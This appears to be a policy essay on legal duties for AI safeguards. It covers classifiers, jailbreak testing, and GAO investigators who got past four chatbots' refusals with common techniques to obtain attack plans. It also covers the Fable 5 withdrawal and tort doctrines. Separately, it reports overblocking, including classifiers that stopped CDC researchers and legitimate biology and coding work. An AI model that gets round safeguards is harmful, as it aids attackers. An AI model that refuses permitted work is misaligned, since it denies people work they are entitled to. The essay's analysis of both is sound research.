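# Legal standards for AI safeguards that no vendor can guarantee

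## Why can no vendor guarantee an AI safeguard, and what kinds of duty can a law impose?

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI model from causing or assisting prohibited harm, such as by helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Legislators have begun to require safeguards from companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. But every safeguard known today sometimes fails. A law can require that no harmful answer ever gets out, that the company take proper care, that it match the best protection available, or that it pay for any resulting damage. Courts could reach opposite verdicts on the same failure depending on which of these duties the law imposes, so it helps to know first why safeguards fail and how far anyone can prevent it.

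### What the safeguards are

Developers use several kinds of safeguard together. In refusal training, the developer trains the model on many examples to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that read the user's request, the model's answer or both, and interrupt when the exchange looks dangerous. The next step varies. When a biology request sets off a classifier on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the general public in June 2026, a model with weaker biological skills answers instead, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

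Account monitoring comes later, when the developer looks for patterns of misuse across past conversations. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes one developer that collects information on users who break its policies and restricts their further use of the model. Access limits determine who can use the model at all. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was holding back its Mythos Preview model because it is good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and that OpenAI had chosen a tiered release for GPT-5.4-Cyber.

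Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that no single layer gives perfect defence, and it relies on a combination of layers, an approach engineers call defence in depth. If two layers each miss one attack in a hundred and their errors are independent, only one attack in ten thousand gets past both. But errors are often related. A request that looks innocent to one AI system may well look innocent to the next, particularly if the same company trained both on similar data.

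### Missed harm and overblocking

A classifier typically produces a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the system blocks a request. Raising the threshold reduces refusals of legitimate requests (overblocking, or false positives) but lets more harmful requests through (missed harm, or false negatives).

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, show how a developer makes the choice in practice. Their team at Anthropic was building classifiers to block requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For its early experiments, the team first set the threshold so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured the missed harm by paying people to try to get past it. The finished system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's ordinary traffic, against 0.38% for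 the previous generation, and also held up better under attack. Better engineering can therefore reduce both errors at once, but for any given classifier, somebody still has to decide how much of one error to accept in order to reduce the other.

Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifier cautious. The classifier also blocked requests that were probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. In biology, this margin was so wide at launch that it covered almost every query. The company explained that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. By August, it had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, cutting the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design were still diverted, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional drug development.

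Overblocking also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reported that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

### Why the errors do not go away

Nobody can write down the exact line between harmful and harmless requests, so developers have a classifier infer it from examples. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, states that better data makes this line more precise, but no model generalises perfectly to requests unlike those in its training data. A computer can check a list of banned phrases exactly, but such a list would be nearly useless because the same phrase can appear in a chemistry lesson and in a plan to poison someone.

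People also look for gaps in safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past them. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class. Anthropic adds a milder category, in which the prompt gets only as far as the safety margin and the answer is very unlikely to be harmful. A statute that used the word "universal" would need to define it, because usage differs. Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on most target questions within one field, while CNAS uses the term for one that works across many requests, possibly in unrelated fields.

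The test results show what a good safeguard can achieve against determined people. Cunningham and colleagues asked testers to extract detailed answers to eight weapons-related questions. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older classifiers, and two in 226,000 against a newer design that reads each answer together with the request that led to it. After more than 1,700 hours of work on the final system, nobody had found one attack that drew out all eight answers in the detail an unprotected model would give. These results measure what these testers managed in the time they had. The paid testing programme had also found no such attack on an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools.

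The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, also found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, although the expert time needed to find them was rising for some models and some kinds of request. Jailbreaks can also become easier to find again. A new method of attack appeared in February 2026, and in April AISI needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to CNAS.

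Even a classifier that understood language perfectly would receive requests that could be either defensive or malicious. Security teams and attackers both look for holes in a company's software. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. If two people type the same words for opposite reasons, a system that reads only the words can't tell them apart. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) lists this among the reasons misuse remains possible, and notes that the US standards agency NIST and others have concluded that nobody can fully secure any AI system. Checking who the user is helps, and is the main reason to limit access, but a person with good credentials can have bad intentions, and accounts can be stolen.

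### What the theory proves

Some of the limits are mathematical. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can block harmful prompts while letting ordinary ones through. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are cryptographic problems that nobody can solve without a fixed amount of computation. The model can do that computation but a much faster filter cannot, so some harmful prompts can be made indistinguishable from innocent ones to the filter. A related theorem covers filters on answers in settings where judging an answer's harm is itself hard, and it holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. These results rule out a general filtering method that works for every model, but they do not show that any model now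 on sale is impossible to filter. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs behave in a contrived way. The results also do not rule out safeguards that use the model's internal workings, as some of Anthropic's newer classifiers do.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce any text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always correctly determine whether an output is permitted. A ban on listed phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would do harm when run does not, and any filter that stops all such programs will also stop infinitely many harmless ones. Real models have a maximum output length, so a perfect filter for them exists in principle, though no general method constructs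 it. The theorem also sets no minimum average error rate, so it does not prove that filters do not work.

A low average error rate can also hide large losses. Suppose a fraction α of all uses comes from attackers, each attacker succeeds with probability σ, and each success costs society at least λ. Then the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, no matter how rarely the filter errs on other uses. A filter could handle 99.99% of traffic correctly and still fail against nearly every skilled attacker. This is why Amer and colleagues want rules against harmful meaning or effect to state a tolerated error rate, along with the pattern of use and the kind of adversary it assumes. They also say perfect enforcement is possible in one case, where a monitor sees every action of a running program, can stop each one, and enforces a ban on a defined list of actions.

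Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested several types of filter on a range of current models and found that the rate of harmful outputs fell as the filters got more computing power, then levelled off above zero.

### The GAO's covert tests

The most direct evidence about products on the market comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated October 2026 and released that November. In spring 2026, investigators posed as ordinary users of the four most-used platforms, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, without telling the developers. They randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios, an attack with an improvised explosive device or an attack on the electrical grid. They published the results without identifying which platform produced each one.

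All four produced a usable plan, each in under 12 hours. In every case the safeguards reacted by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got round them with techniques the GAO describes as common. The agency then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The GAO notes that the underlying information was not new, but the platforms assembled it within hours, which would otherwise take weeks or months.

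A safeguard can mostly work and still fail. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company reviewed more than 300 of the GAO's prompts and found that a third had drawn benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections to something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's technology audits, said this was almost a demonstration of the safeguards, but that his team had still got what it was after.

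ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that investigators ran the experiment only once per platform, so the results establish that each safeguard could fail but not how often. The results also cannot be used to rank the platforms, since each faced different scenarios, and Anthropic objected to the comparison. All four companies say they have improved their safeguards since. For a lawyer, the most important word in the report may be "common", because a failure against a well-known technique is much harder to excuse than a failure against one that nobody had seen before.

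### Duties of conduct and duties of result

Lawyers dealt with uncertain outcomes long before AI. In the 1920s the French jurist René Demogue divided obligations into two kinds. Under an obligation of means, or duty of conduct, a person must take certain care or certain measures, and breaks the duty only by failing to take them. A doctor, for example, owes careful treatment, not a cure. Under an obligation of result, the person must bring about the outcome, as a carrier must deliver a parcel. Who has to prove what depends largely on this classification. The owner of a lost parcel need only show that it never arrived, and the carrier must then show an excuse the law accepts, such as an event beyond its control. A patient who did not recover generally has to show what the doctor did wrong.

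The same division appears in the Principles of International Commercial Contracts, a model set of contract rules from the intergovernmental institute UNIDROIT. Under Article 5.1.4, a party with a duty of result must achieve that result, while a party with a duty of best efforts must do what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in the same circumstances (UNIDROIT, 2016). Article 5.1.5 lists factors for deciding which duty applies when the contract is unclear: the wording of the obligation, the price and other terms, the degree of risk normally involved in reaching the result, and the other party's ability to influence performance.

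These contract rules don't bind a legislature, but they apply quite well to AI safeguards. The risk of failure is high, which suggests a duty of conduct. The factor about influence is harder to apply, because the person who most affects whether a safeguard holds is often the attacker, who is not a party to the contract. The price might suggest a duty of result instead, if a vendor charged extra for a promise of safety.

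Each article applies to the extent that an obligation involves its kind of duty, so a single law can contain both kinds. A duty of result is fair for testing a model before release, keeping records and reporting incidents on time, because the developer controls whether it does these things. It is also fair for a ban on listed actions that a monitor can fully observe and stop. A duty of result would be unfair for a promise that no user will ever extract a harmful answer, for the reasons above.

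### Four standards

Best efforts is a duty of conduct that requires a party to do what a diligent party in the same position would do to reach the goal. A leading AI developer is compared with another leading developer, not a hobbyist. Trans-Lex, an online collection of principles of international commercial law, explains that parties choose the phrase when success is uncertain at the time of signing. It gives the example of obtaining clearance from a competition authority, where the outcome also depends on someone else's decision.

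Reasonable care, the standard of negligence law, requires precautions in proportion to the likelihood and gravity of foreseeable harm. A developer whose model could help with mass killing must therefore do far more than one whose model writes recipes. The developer may stop adding precautions when the burden of another would far outweigh the risk it removes.

A state-of-the-art standard compares the safeguard with the most effective measures established at a given time, so a company can take what it considers reasonable care and still fall short. Statutes define the term differently, which matters because a technique that works in a research paper may be years away from working in a product. The standard also changes over time. The advantage can shift between attackers and defenders within months, so a safeguard that met the standard at launch may not meet it for long.

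Under strict liability, a producer pays for harm its product caused whether or not it was at fault, although for products the claimant usually still has to show a defect. This shifts the cost of residual risk, the risk that remains after the required safeguards are in place, from the victim to the company. It does not by itself specify which safeguards to install.

### Who enforces the duty

The same legal wording can also have quite different effects depending on who enforces it. A regulator can inspect, order changes, impose a fine or take a product off the market before anyone is hurt. Export controls took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department applied them to the model and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. A regulator can also examine the whole system, including its error rates and procedures, without waiting for a bad answer.

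In a damages claim, an injured person must normally link the injury to the developer's conduct or product, and that link can be hard to prove. If the information was already public, as the GAO says of the material in its tests, the developer will argue that the attacker could have acted without the model, and the claimant will answer that the model saved months of work.

A criminal offence needs the most careful drafting. Prosecutors must meet a higher standard of proof, and for serious crimes they usually have to show a guilty state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Every serious developer knows that its safeguards will sometimes fail, and several say so in public. An offence of knowingly releasing a model that can assist serious harm would therefore, read literally, cover all these developers. The drafter would have to specify what else the developer must have known, for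 instance that a particular bypass was in use and that a fix was available.

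## What happens when the law demands a guarantee?

In June 2026 the US government came close to imposing a duty of result on an AI safeguard. It forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and officials reportedly would not let the model return until it had safeguards that nobody could get around. Fable 5 returned nineteen days later, though people could still get around its safeguards. No other leading developer has faced anything so close to an absolute standard, but that standard never appeared in a statute or regulation.

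### The order against Fable 5

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covered. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that its section on the framework does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

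Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, before the framework existed. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told the company. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government learned of it almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

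The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or take the models off the market. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived shortly after 5 p.m., and by 10 p.m. both models were offline.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so the restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody. Commerce had previously sent chip exporters similar letters about specific trading partners, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called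 the breadth of this one unprecedented.

It is less clear what officials wanted in return for lifting the restriction. Herrera and Nolan, citing press accounts, wrote that officials were insisting on safeguards for Fable that no one could bypass, while many security experts said they knew of no technical fix that would do this. But David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, wrote publicly that weekend that the issue was serious but should be easy to resolve. Perhaps some officials only wanted Anthropic to close this one bypass. That would be a very different legal demand, because a developer can close a known bypass and show that it no longer works, but cannot show that no others exist.

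### Two accounts of the same evidence

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents Sacks's account alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said that a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a bypass serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the company refused. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls came only after officials had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

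Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He testified that the government had relied on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call, and had not put the letter through an interagency review because the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If so, improving Fable's safeguards would not have solved that problem.

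Anthropic gave its account on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it had reviewed showed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Before launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also objected to the precedent, arguing that if regulators recalled every model with one narrow jailbreak, no frontier developer could release anything.

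Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. In one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's findings, denied that they showed a jailbreak. In *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026), she says the prompts asked for the kind of work that defenders need a model to do.

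Anthropic's account is better documented than the government's. Anthropic named the models it tested, so others with access to Amazon's report could repeat the comparison, whereas the government has published no evidence. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5. It doesn't show what a hostile and more patient user might have got with the same method, which is presumably what worried officials.

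Lawyers disagreed about whether Commerce had the power to do this. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful, partly because Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted foreign nationals from all countries. People who prompt the model also never receive its code or its weights (the numbers that make up the model), so Anthropic may not have exported anything. The firm Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

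### What the government accepted instead

On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or "should circumstances change", according to the letter quoted in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (techpartner.news).

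Anthropic also trained a new classifier to catch the reported technique. The company says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers it misses are not detailed enough to help an attacker. Even for this one technique, that falls well short of a guarantee. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and account monitoring ought to detect a hundred of them. Still, the share of attempts blocked can make a safeguard look much stronger than it is against someone who keeps trying.

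The improvement came with more overblocking, as the new classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. This is a little awkward for the government, because Kessler had named CAISI when the committee asked who in the department assesses such risks.

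Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators early access to new models and their safeguards, and to have its engineers help with the testing. It said it would tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks, give the government new safeguards to test, and show officials its reports on attackers before it publishes them. It is also drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

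Almost all of these are duties of conduct, which Anthropic could honour even if someone jailbroke Fable 5. But under Lutnick's reservation, a new jailbreak might well count as a change of circumstances. In that case, Anthropic still has something close to a duty of result, which no text defines.

Critics with different politics objected to this vagueness. The libertarian Cato Institute complained that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few trusted partners, and it waited until July for approval to release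 the model widely. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August and declined to publish it. Kessler had already told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to restrict a model if its developer stays outside the process.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* suggests a better procedure. Commerce would publish its criteria, including how severe a flaw must be to count as a national emergency rather than something the developer can patch. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it on new evidence. Officials would have struggled to make such a finding about Fable 5 on the public evidence. Anthropic itself wants the government to have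 statutory power to block unsafe releases, so the two sides disagree more over the test for using that power than over whether it should exist.

### Does the law ever require the impossible?

Anthropic could have argued in court that the reported condition was impossible to meet. Under an old legal maxim, *lex non cogit ad impossibilia*, the law does not compel the impossible, but courts have treated the maxim as much less than a complete defence.

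California's highest court considered the maxim in a dispute about guns. A 2007 state law required certain new models of semiautomatic pistol to stamp tiny identifying characters onto each cartridge as they fire (microstamping), so that police can trace a spent cartridge to the gun. The National Shooting Sports Foundation, a trade association, argued that nobody could build a pistol that did this as the law required, and relied on a section of the state's Civil Code that reads "The law never requires impossibilities". An appeal court assumed that the claim was true and ruled that a judge could invalidate the requirement if the association proved it.

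The California Supreme Court disagreed with the appeal court in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. State of California* (2018). Justice Goodwin Liu wrote, in the opinion quoted by Courthouse News, that the maxim helps a court interpret a statute but does not allow the court to strike one down. Impossibility can occasionally excuse a person who fails to comply, if the legislature would have intended that, but the statute stays in force for everyone else. The court did not decide whether microstamping was possible, and the association had not asked it to rule on whether the statute was constitutional. Government Technology reports that Justice Ming Chin agreed with the outcome but wanted the court to make clear that manufacturers had a valid defence if the state prosecuted them.

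After the ruling, the gun makers did not develop a microstamping pistol, and the association's lawyer said that no new semiautomatic models would go on sale in California. Smith & Wesson had already announced in 2014 that it would pull some guns from the state instead of complying, and Reason (2018) remarked that a cynic might take this for the law's real purpose. Five weeks after the ruling, a federal appeals court upheld the requirement against a constitutional challenge in *Pena v. Lindley* (2018). A federal judge blocked it in 2023 under the Second Amendment. That same year the legislature passed Senate Bill 452, under which a new microstamping duty begins only if an agency finds the technology viable.

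### When an agency predicts what is possible

Agencies can get that answer wrong, sometimes on purpose. Congress wanted American fuel to contain more cellulosic biofuel, made from the tough, woody parts of plants, and set a 2012 target equivalent to 500 million gallons of ethanol. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to reduce the target if it projected lower production, and it projected 8.65 million gallons. In *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* (2013), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, threw out even that projection as too optimistic.

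The judges accepted that Congress meant to promote the fuel. But Congress had told the EPA to project how much producers would make, and a projection has to aim at accuracy. The agency had instead tilted its method upwards to encourage investment, and oil refiners and importers, who had to buy the fuel or pay, bore the cost. McGuireWoods' *D.C. Circuit Concludes EPA Cannot Use RFS Authority to Drive Cellulosic Biofuels* quotes the court's summary: "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." The EPA later agreed to reconsider its figure for 2013 as well.

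The refiners could do little to increase biofuel production, but an AI developer can respond to legal pressure because it trains the model and designs the safeguards. A small company that builds a medical chatbot on somebody else's model is more like a refiner. If a jailbreak exploits a weakness in the underlying model, the company can add its own filter or change supplier, but it cannot retrain the model. The ruling also partly protects any company whose duty depends on a regulator's forecast. If a statute requires an agency to demand whatever level of protection it projects developers can achieve, the agency must forecast honestly, however much it would like the technology to improve.

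### A manager who could not have prevented it

Criminal law gives more weight to impossibility because its penalties affect a person's liberty and reputation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the government prosecuted John Park, the president of a national supermarket chain, after inspectors found rodents in the company's Baltimore food warehouse. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows a conviction without proof that the defendant intended or knew of the violation. The US Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction because his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation.

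The same judgment recognises a defence for a manager who was powerless to do either. The manager must offer some evidence of this, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. The Court explained that the Act demands the highest foresight and vigilance but, as a criminal law, does not require what is objectively impossible. The defence did not help Park. He had relied on subordinates to deal with the problem, but he already knew of similar conditions at a warehouse in Philadelphia, which gave him reason enough to doubt that the arrangement worked.

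A similar offence for AI executives would raise a difficult question about what counts as power. Nobody at Anthropic can make Fable 5 immune to jailbreaks, but its chief executive can decide not to release a model, or withdraw one that runs on servers the company controls. A withdrawal in June took less than five hours. A court might reasonably conclude that someone with those options was not powerless. If a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, its executives have full control until then and almost none afterwards, so an offence would have to focus on the decision to publish.

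### Hard now or out of reach for good

Environmental lawyers followed the microstamping case closely because much of their field depends on technology-forcing rules, which set a standard that an industry cannot yet meet in order to make it develop the technology to meet it. The best-known American example is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which told carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90% within roughly five years, when none of them knew how. Congress and the EPA had to postpone the deadlines, but most 1975 model-year cars had a catalytic converter.

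Legal Planet's *Environmental Law Professors File Amicus Brief in Defense of Technology-Forcing* (2017) describes a brief in which thirteen Californian law professors defended rules of this kind to the state's Supreme Court. Their position is attractive because, if a company could escape a standard by showing that nobody meets it today, every company in the industry would have a reason to make sure that nobody did. Courts do ask for some realism, at least from agencies. In a 2002 case that Midpage's *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013) summarises, the D.C. Circuit allowed a technology-forcing standard that regulators could justify with plausible steps for developing the technology.

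A legislature could write such a rule for AI safeguards, for example by requiring that by a given date no more than a stated share of attacks succeed in a specified test, with the limit set below what any current product achieves. Developers would know the target and could show when they had met it. A rule that nobody may ever be able to bypass the safeguard provides neither a defined target nor a way to show compliance. If a developer hired the best attackers in the world for a year and none succeeded, it would have shown only that those attackers failed in that year, but the rule covers every prompt that anyone might ever write.

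The demand is not impossible to meet in principle, since Amer and colleagues' theorem leaves room for a perfect filter on real models. But no finite amount of testing would confirm that a developer had found one.

Requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose are harder to handle, because a better filter will not help and identity checks only reduce the problem. A developer that must stop every harmful use has to refuse legitimate users too, so requiring a perfect safeguard for such a capability amounts to a ban on offering it.

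### The case for an absolute demand

For some capabilities, a ban may be the right policy. A law that allows companies to release a model only if nobody can use it to make a particular weapon does not require the impossible, because a company can comply by not releasing the model. Smith & Wesson complied with California's law by leaving part of the market, and Anthropic complied with the June order by switching two models off. Neither company could comply and keep selling the same product, but the maxim about impossibility has never entitled anyone to do both.

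The argument is strongest where a single successful attack could kill a great many people. If the damage is large enough, halving the attackers' success rate still leaves an intolerable expected loss, and a regulator does better to keep attackers away from the model. Compensation afterwards is a poor alternative, since no company could pay for a pandemic. Anthropic already accepts a version of this reasoning, as it has never offered Mythos 5 to the general public. Vetted users can still use a model for defence when the public has no access to it.

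The Fable 5 case is a poor example of this argument because the capability the model showed in the Amazon report was not special. If eight other models can write the same exploit, withdrawing one model makes almost nobody safer. An absolute rule would have to cover a new capability and apply to every model that has it. Even then, an American rule would not remove models that foreign developers have already released.

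An absolute test is also much easier to defend before a model's release than three days after it. Withholding a model disappoints people who wanted it, but a recall also takes it away from people who have come to depend on it. Close US allies were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems when they lost access, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

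The more practical danger is selective enforcement. If every developer's safeguards can fail, every developer is in breach of an absolute standard, and officials can choose whom to pursue. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. The order may have been unrelated to that dispute, but without a published standard, outsiders cannot check, and a company in Anthropic's position has little basis for contesting an order.

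An absolute rule can also discourage people from reporting flaws. Amazon's researchers acted as a security team should when they told Anthropic what they had found, and within days the government had taken the model off the market. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with officials and might keep more of their models in-house. A legislature that still wants an absolute rule could reduce this risk by naming the prohibited capability and deciding before release whether a model has it, so that a developer could later report a jailbreak without giving the government proof that it had broken the law.

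## What does a duty of best efforts or reasonable care require?

Under a duty of conduct, a developer can lose control of a model, or someone can jailbreak it, without the developer breaking the law. A court has to decide whether the company did enough beforehand, which is harder than checking whether the safeguard failed. Judges have been deciding that question for about a century, mostly in cases about barges, coal mines and, more recently, stolen data. California raised the same question in a lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026.

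### Weighing a precaution against the risk

In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose from a pier in New York harbour after a tug's crew had adjusted the mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's hull, and sank with a cargo of flour owned by the US government. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have reported the leak, and nearby tugs had pumps that would have kept the barge afloat. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a federal appeals court in New York had to decide whether the attendant's absence made the barge's owner partly to blame for the loss.

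Under Judge Learned Hand's test, the barge owner is at fault for leaving out a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the loss if that harm happens. The wartime harbour was crowded and tugs were constantly moving barges, so the risk was considerable, while keeping an attendant aboard during working hours cost little. Hand therefore held that the owner had to bear part of the loss.

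Most precautions only reduce a risk, so it is useful to compare the cost of one more precaution with the expected loss it removes. Suppose a developer faces a 5% chance each year of an accident that would cost other people $1 billion. A monitoring system that costs $20 million a year and cuts the chance to 2% saves an expected $30 million, so reasonable care requires it. A second system at the same price that cuts the chance from 2% to 1% saves only $10 million, and the developer may leave it out. If the accident then happens, the developer has not been negligent, even though it knew of the 2% risk and could have halved it.

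The burden of a precaution also includes what legitimate users lose. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, for example, began to interrupt harmless coding, and a court applying Hand's test ought to count that lost work as part of the burden.

The arithmetic is much less helpful for rare catastrophes. If an attack would cost $1 trillion, a precaution that lowers its yearly probability by one in 100,000 is worth $10 million a year, while one that lowers it by one in a million is worth $1 million. Nobody has the experience to tell those two probabilities apart, so each side's expert can reach the answer that side prefers. Hand admitted in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that courts can rarely put numbers on these quantities. Judges usually tell juries simply to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done.

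A promise of best efforts can require more. The brewer Falstaff promised to use its best efforts to keep sales of Ballantine beer high when it bought the brand. It then cut back on promotion because the brand was losing money. In *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing* (1979), the same New York court held that Falstaff did not have to ruin itself for Ballantine, but could not put its own profits ahead of everything else. A developer that promised best efforts to prevent misuse might therefore have to accept some loss of business that simply balancing costs would let it avoid. Courts differ on how far the phrase goes beyond reasonable effort, so a legislature that borrows it, as the EU did for copyright on online platforms, should define it.

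### When the whole industry does too little

Developers often defend a safeguard by pointing out that their competitors use the same one. The leading American case on that defence concerns two tugs that left Virginia in March 1928 towing coal barges. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and two barges sank with their cargo. Other tugs heard radio forecasts of the storm and took shelter, but neither of these tugs had a working receiver, and few tug companies supplied receivers.

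In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually a fair guide to proper care, but said that a whole trade can be slow to adopt a useful device and that "courts must in the end say what is required". In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) attribute the result to the cost of a radio compared with the value of the lost cargo, a comparison Hand later expressed as a formula.

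Industry custom helps plaintiffs more than defendants. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that courts treat a failure to follow the industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, while compliance with regulations is usually necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. If the leading developers all screen answers about biological weapons with a classifier, a developer's failure to do so would be strong evidence that it was negligent.

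Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that a reasonable developer must know the techniques in common use but need not adopt cutting-edge research not yet established in practice. The test is objective, so an unpaid hobbyist who builds models can't plead ignorance of what any prudent developer would know.

Courts generally judge doctors and lawyers more leniently, by the standard of customary care. Under this standard, a doctor who follows a recognised school of thought has taken due care even if other doctors strongly disagree. Choi thinks this may suit AI better for now, because practices are changing fast and engineers disagree about which are safest. Developers would have to testify about what the custom is, and a court could still punish obviously unacceptable practices. But only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and they are racing one another. If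 they all leave out the same precaution, they would all still meet the standard of customary care, which is the result Hand refused to accept for the tugs.

### So far as is reasonably practicable

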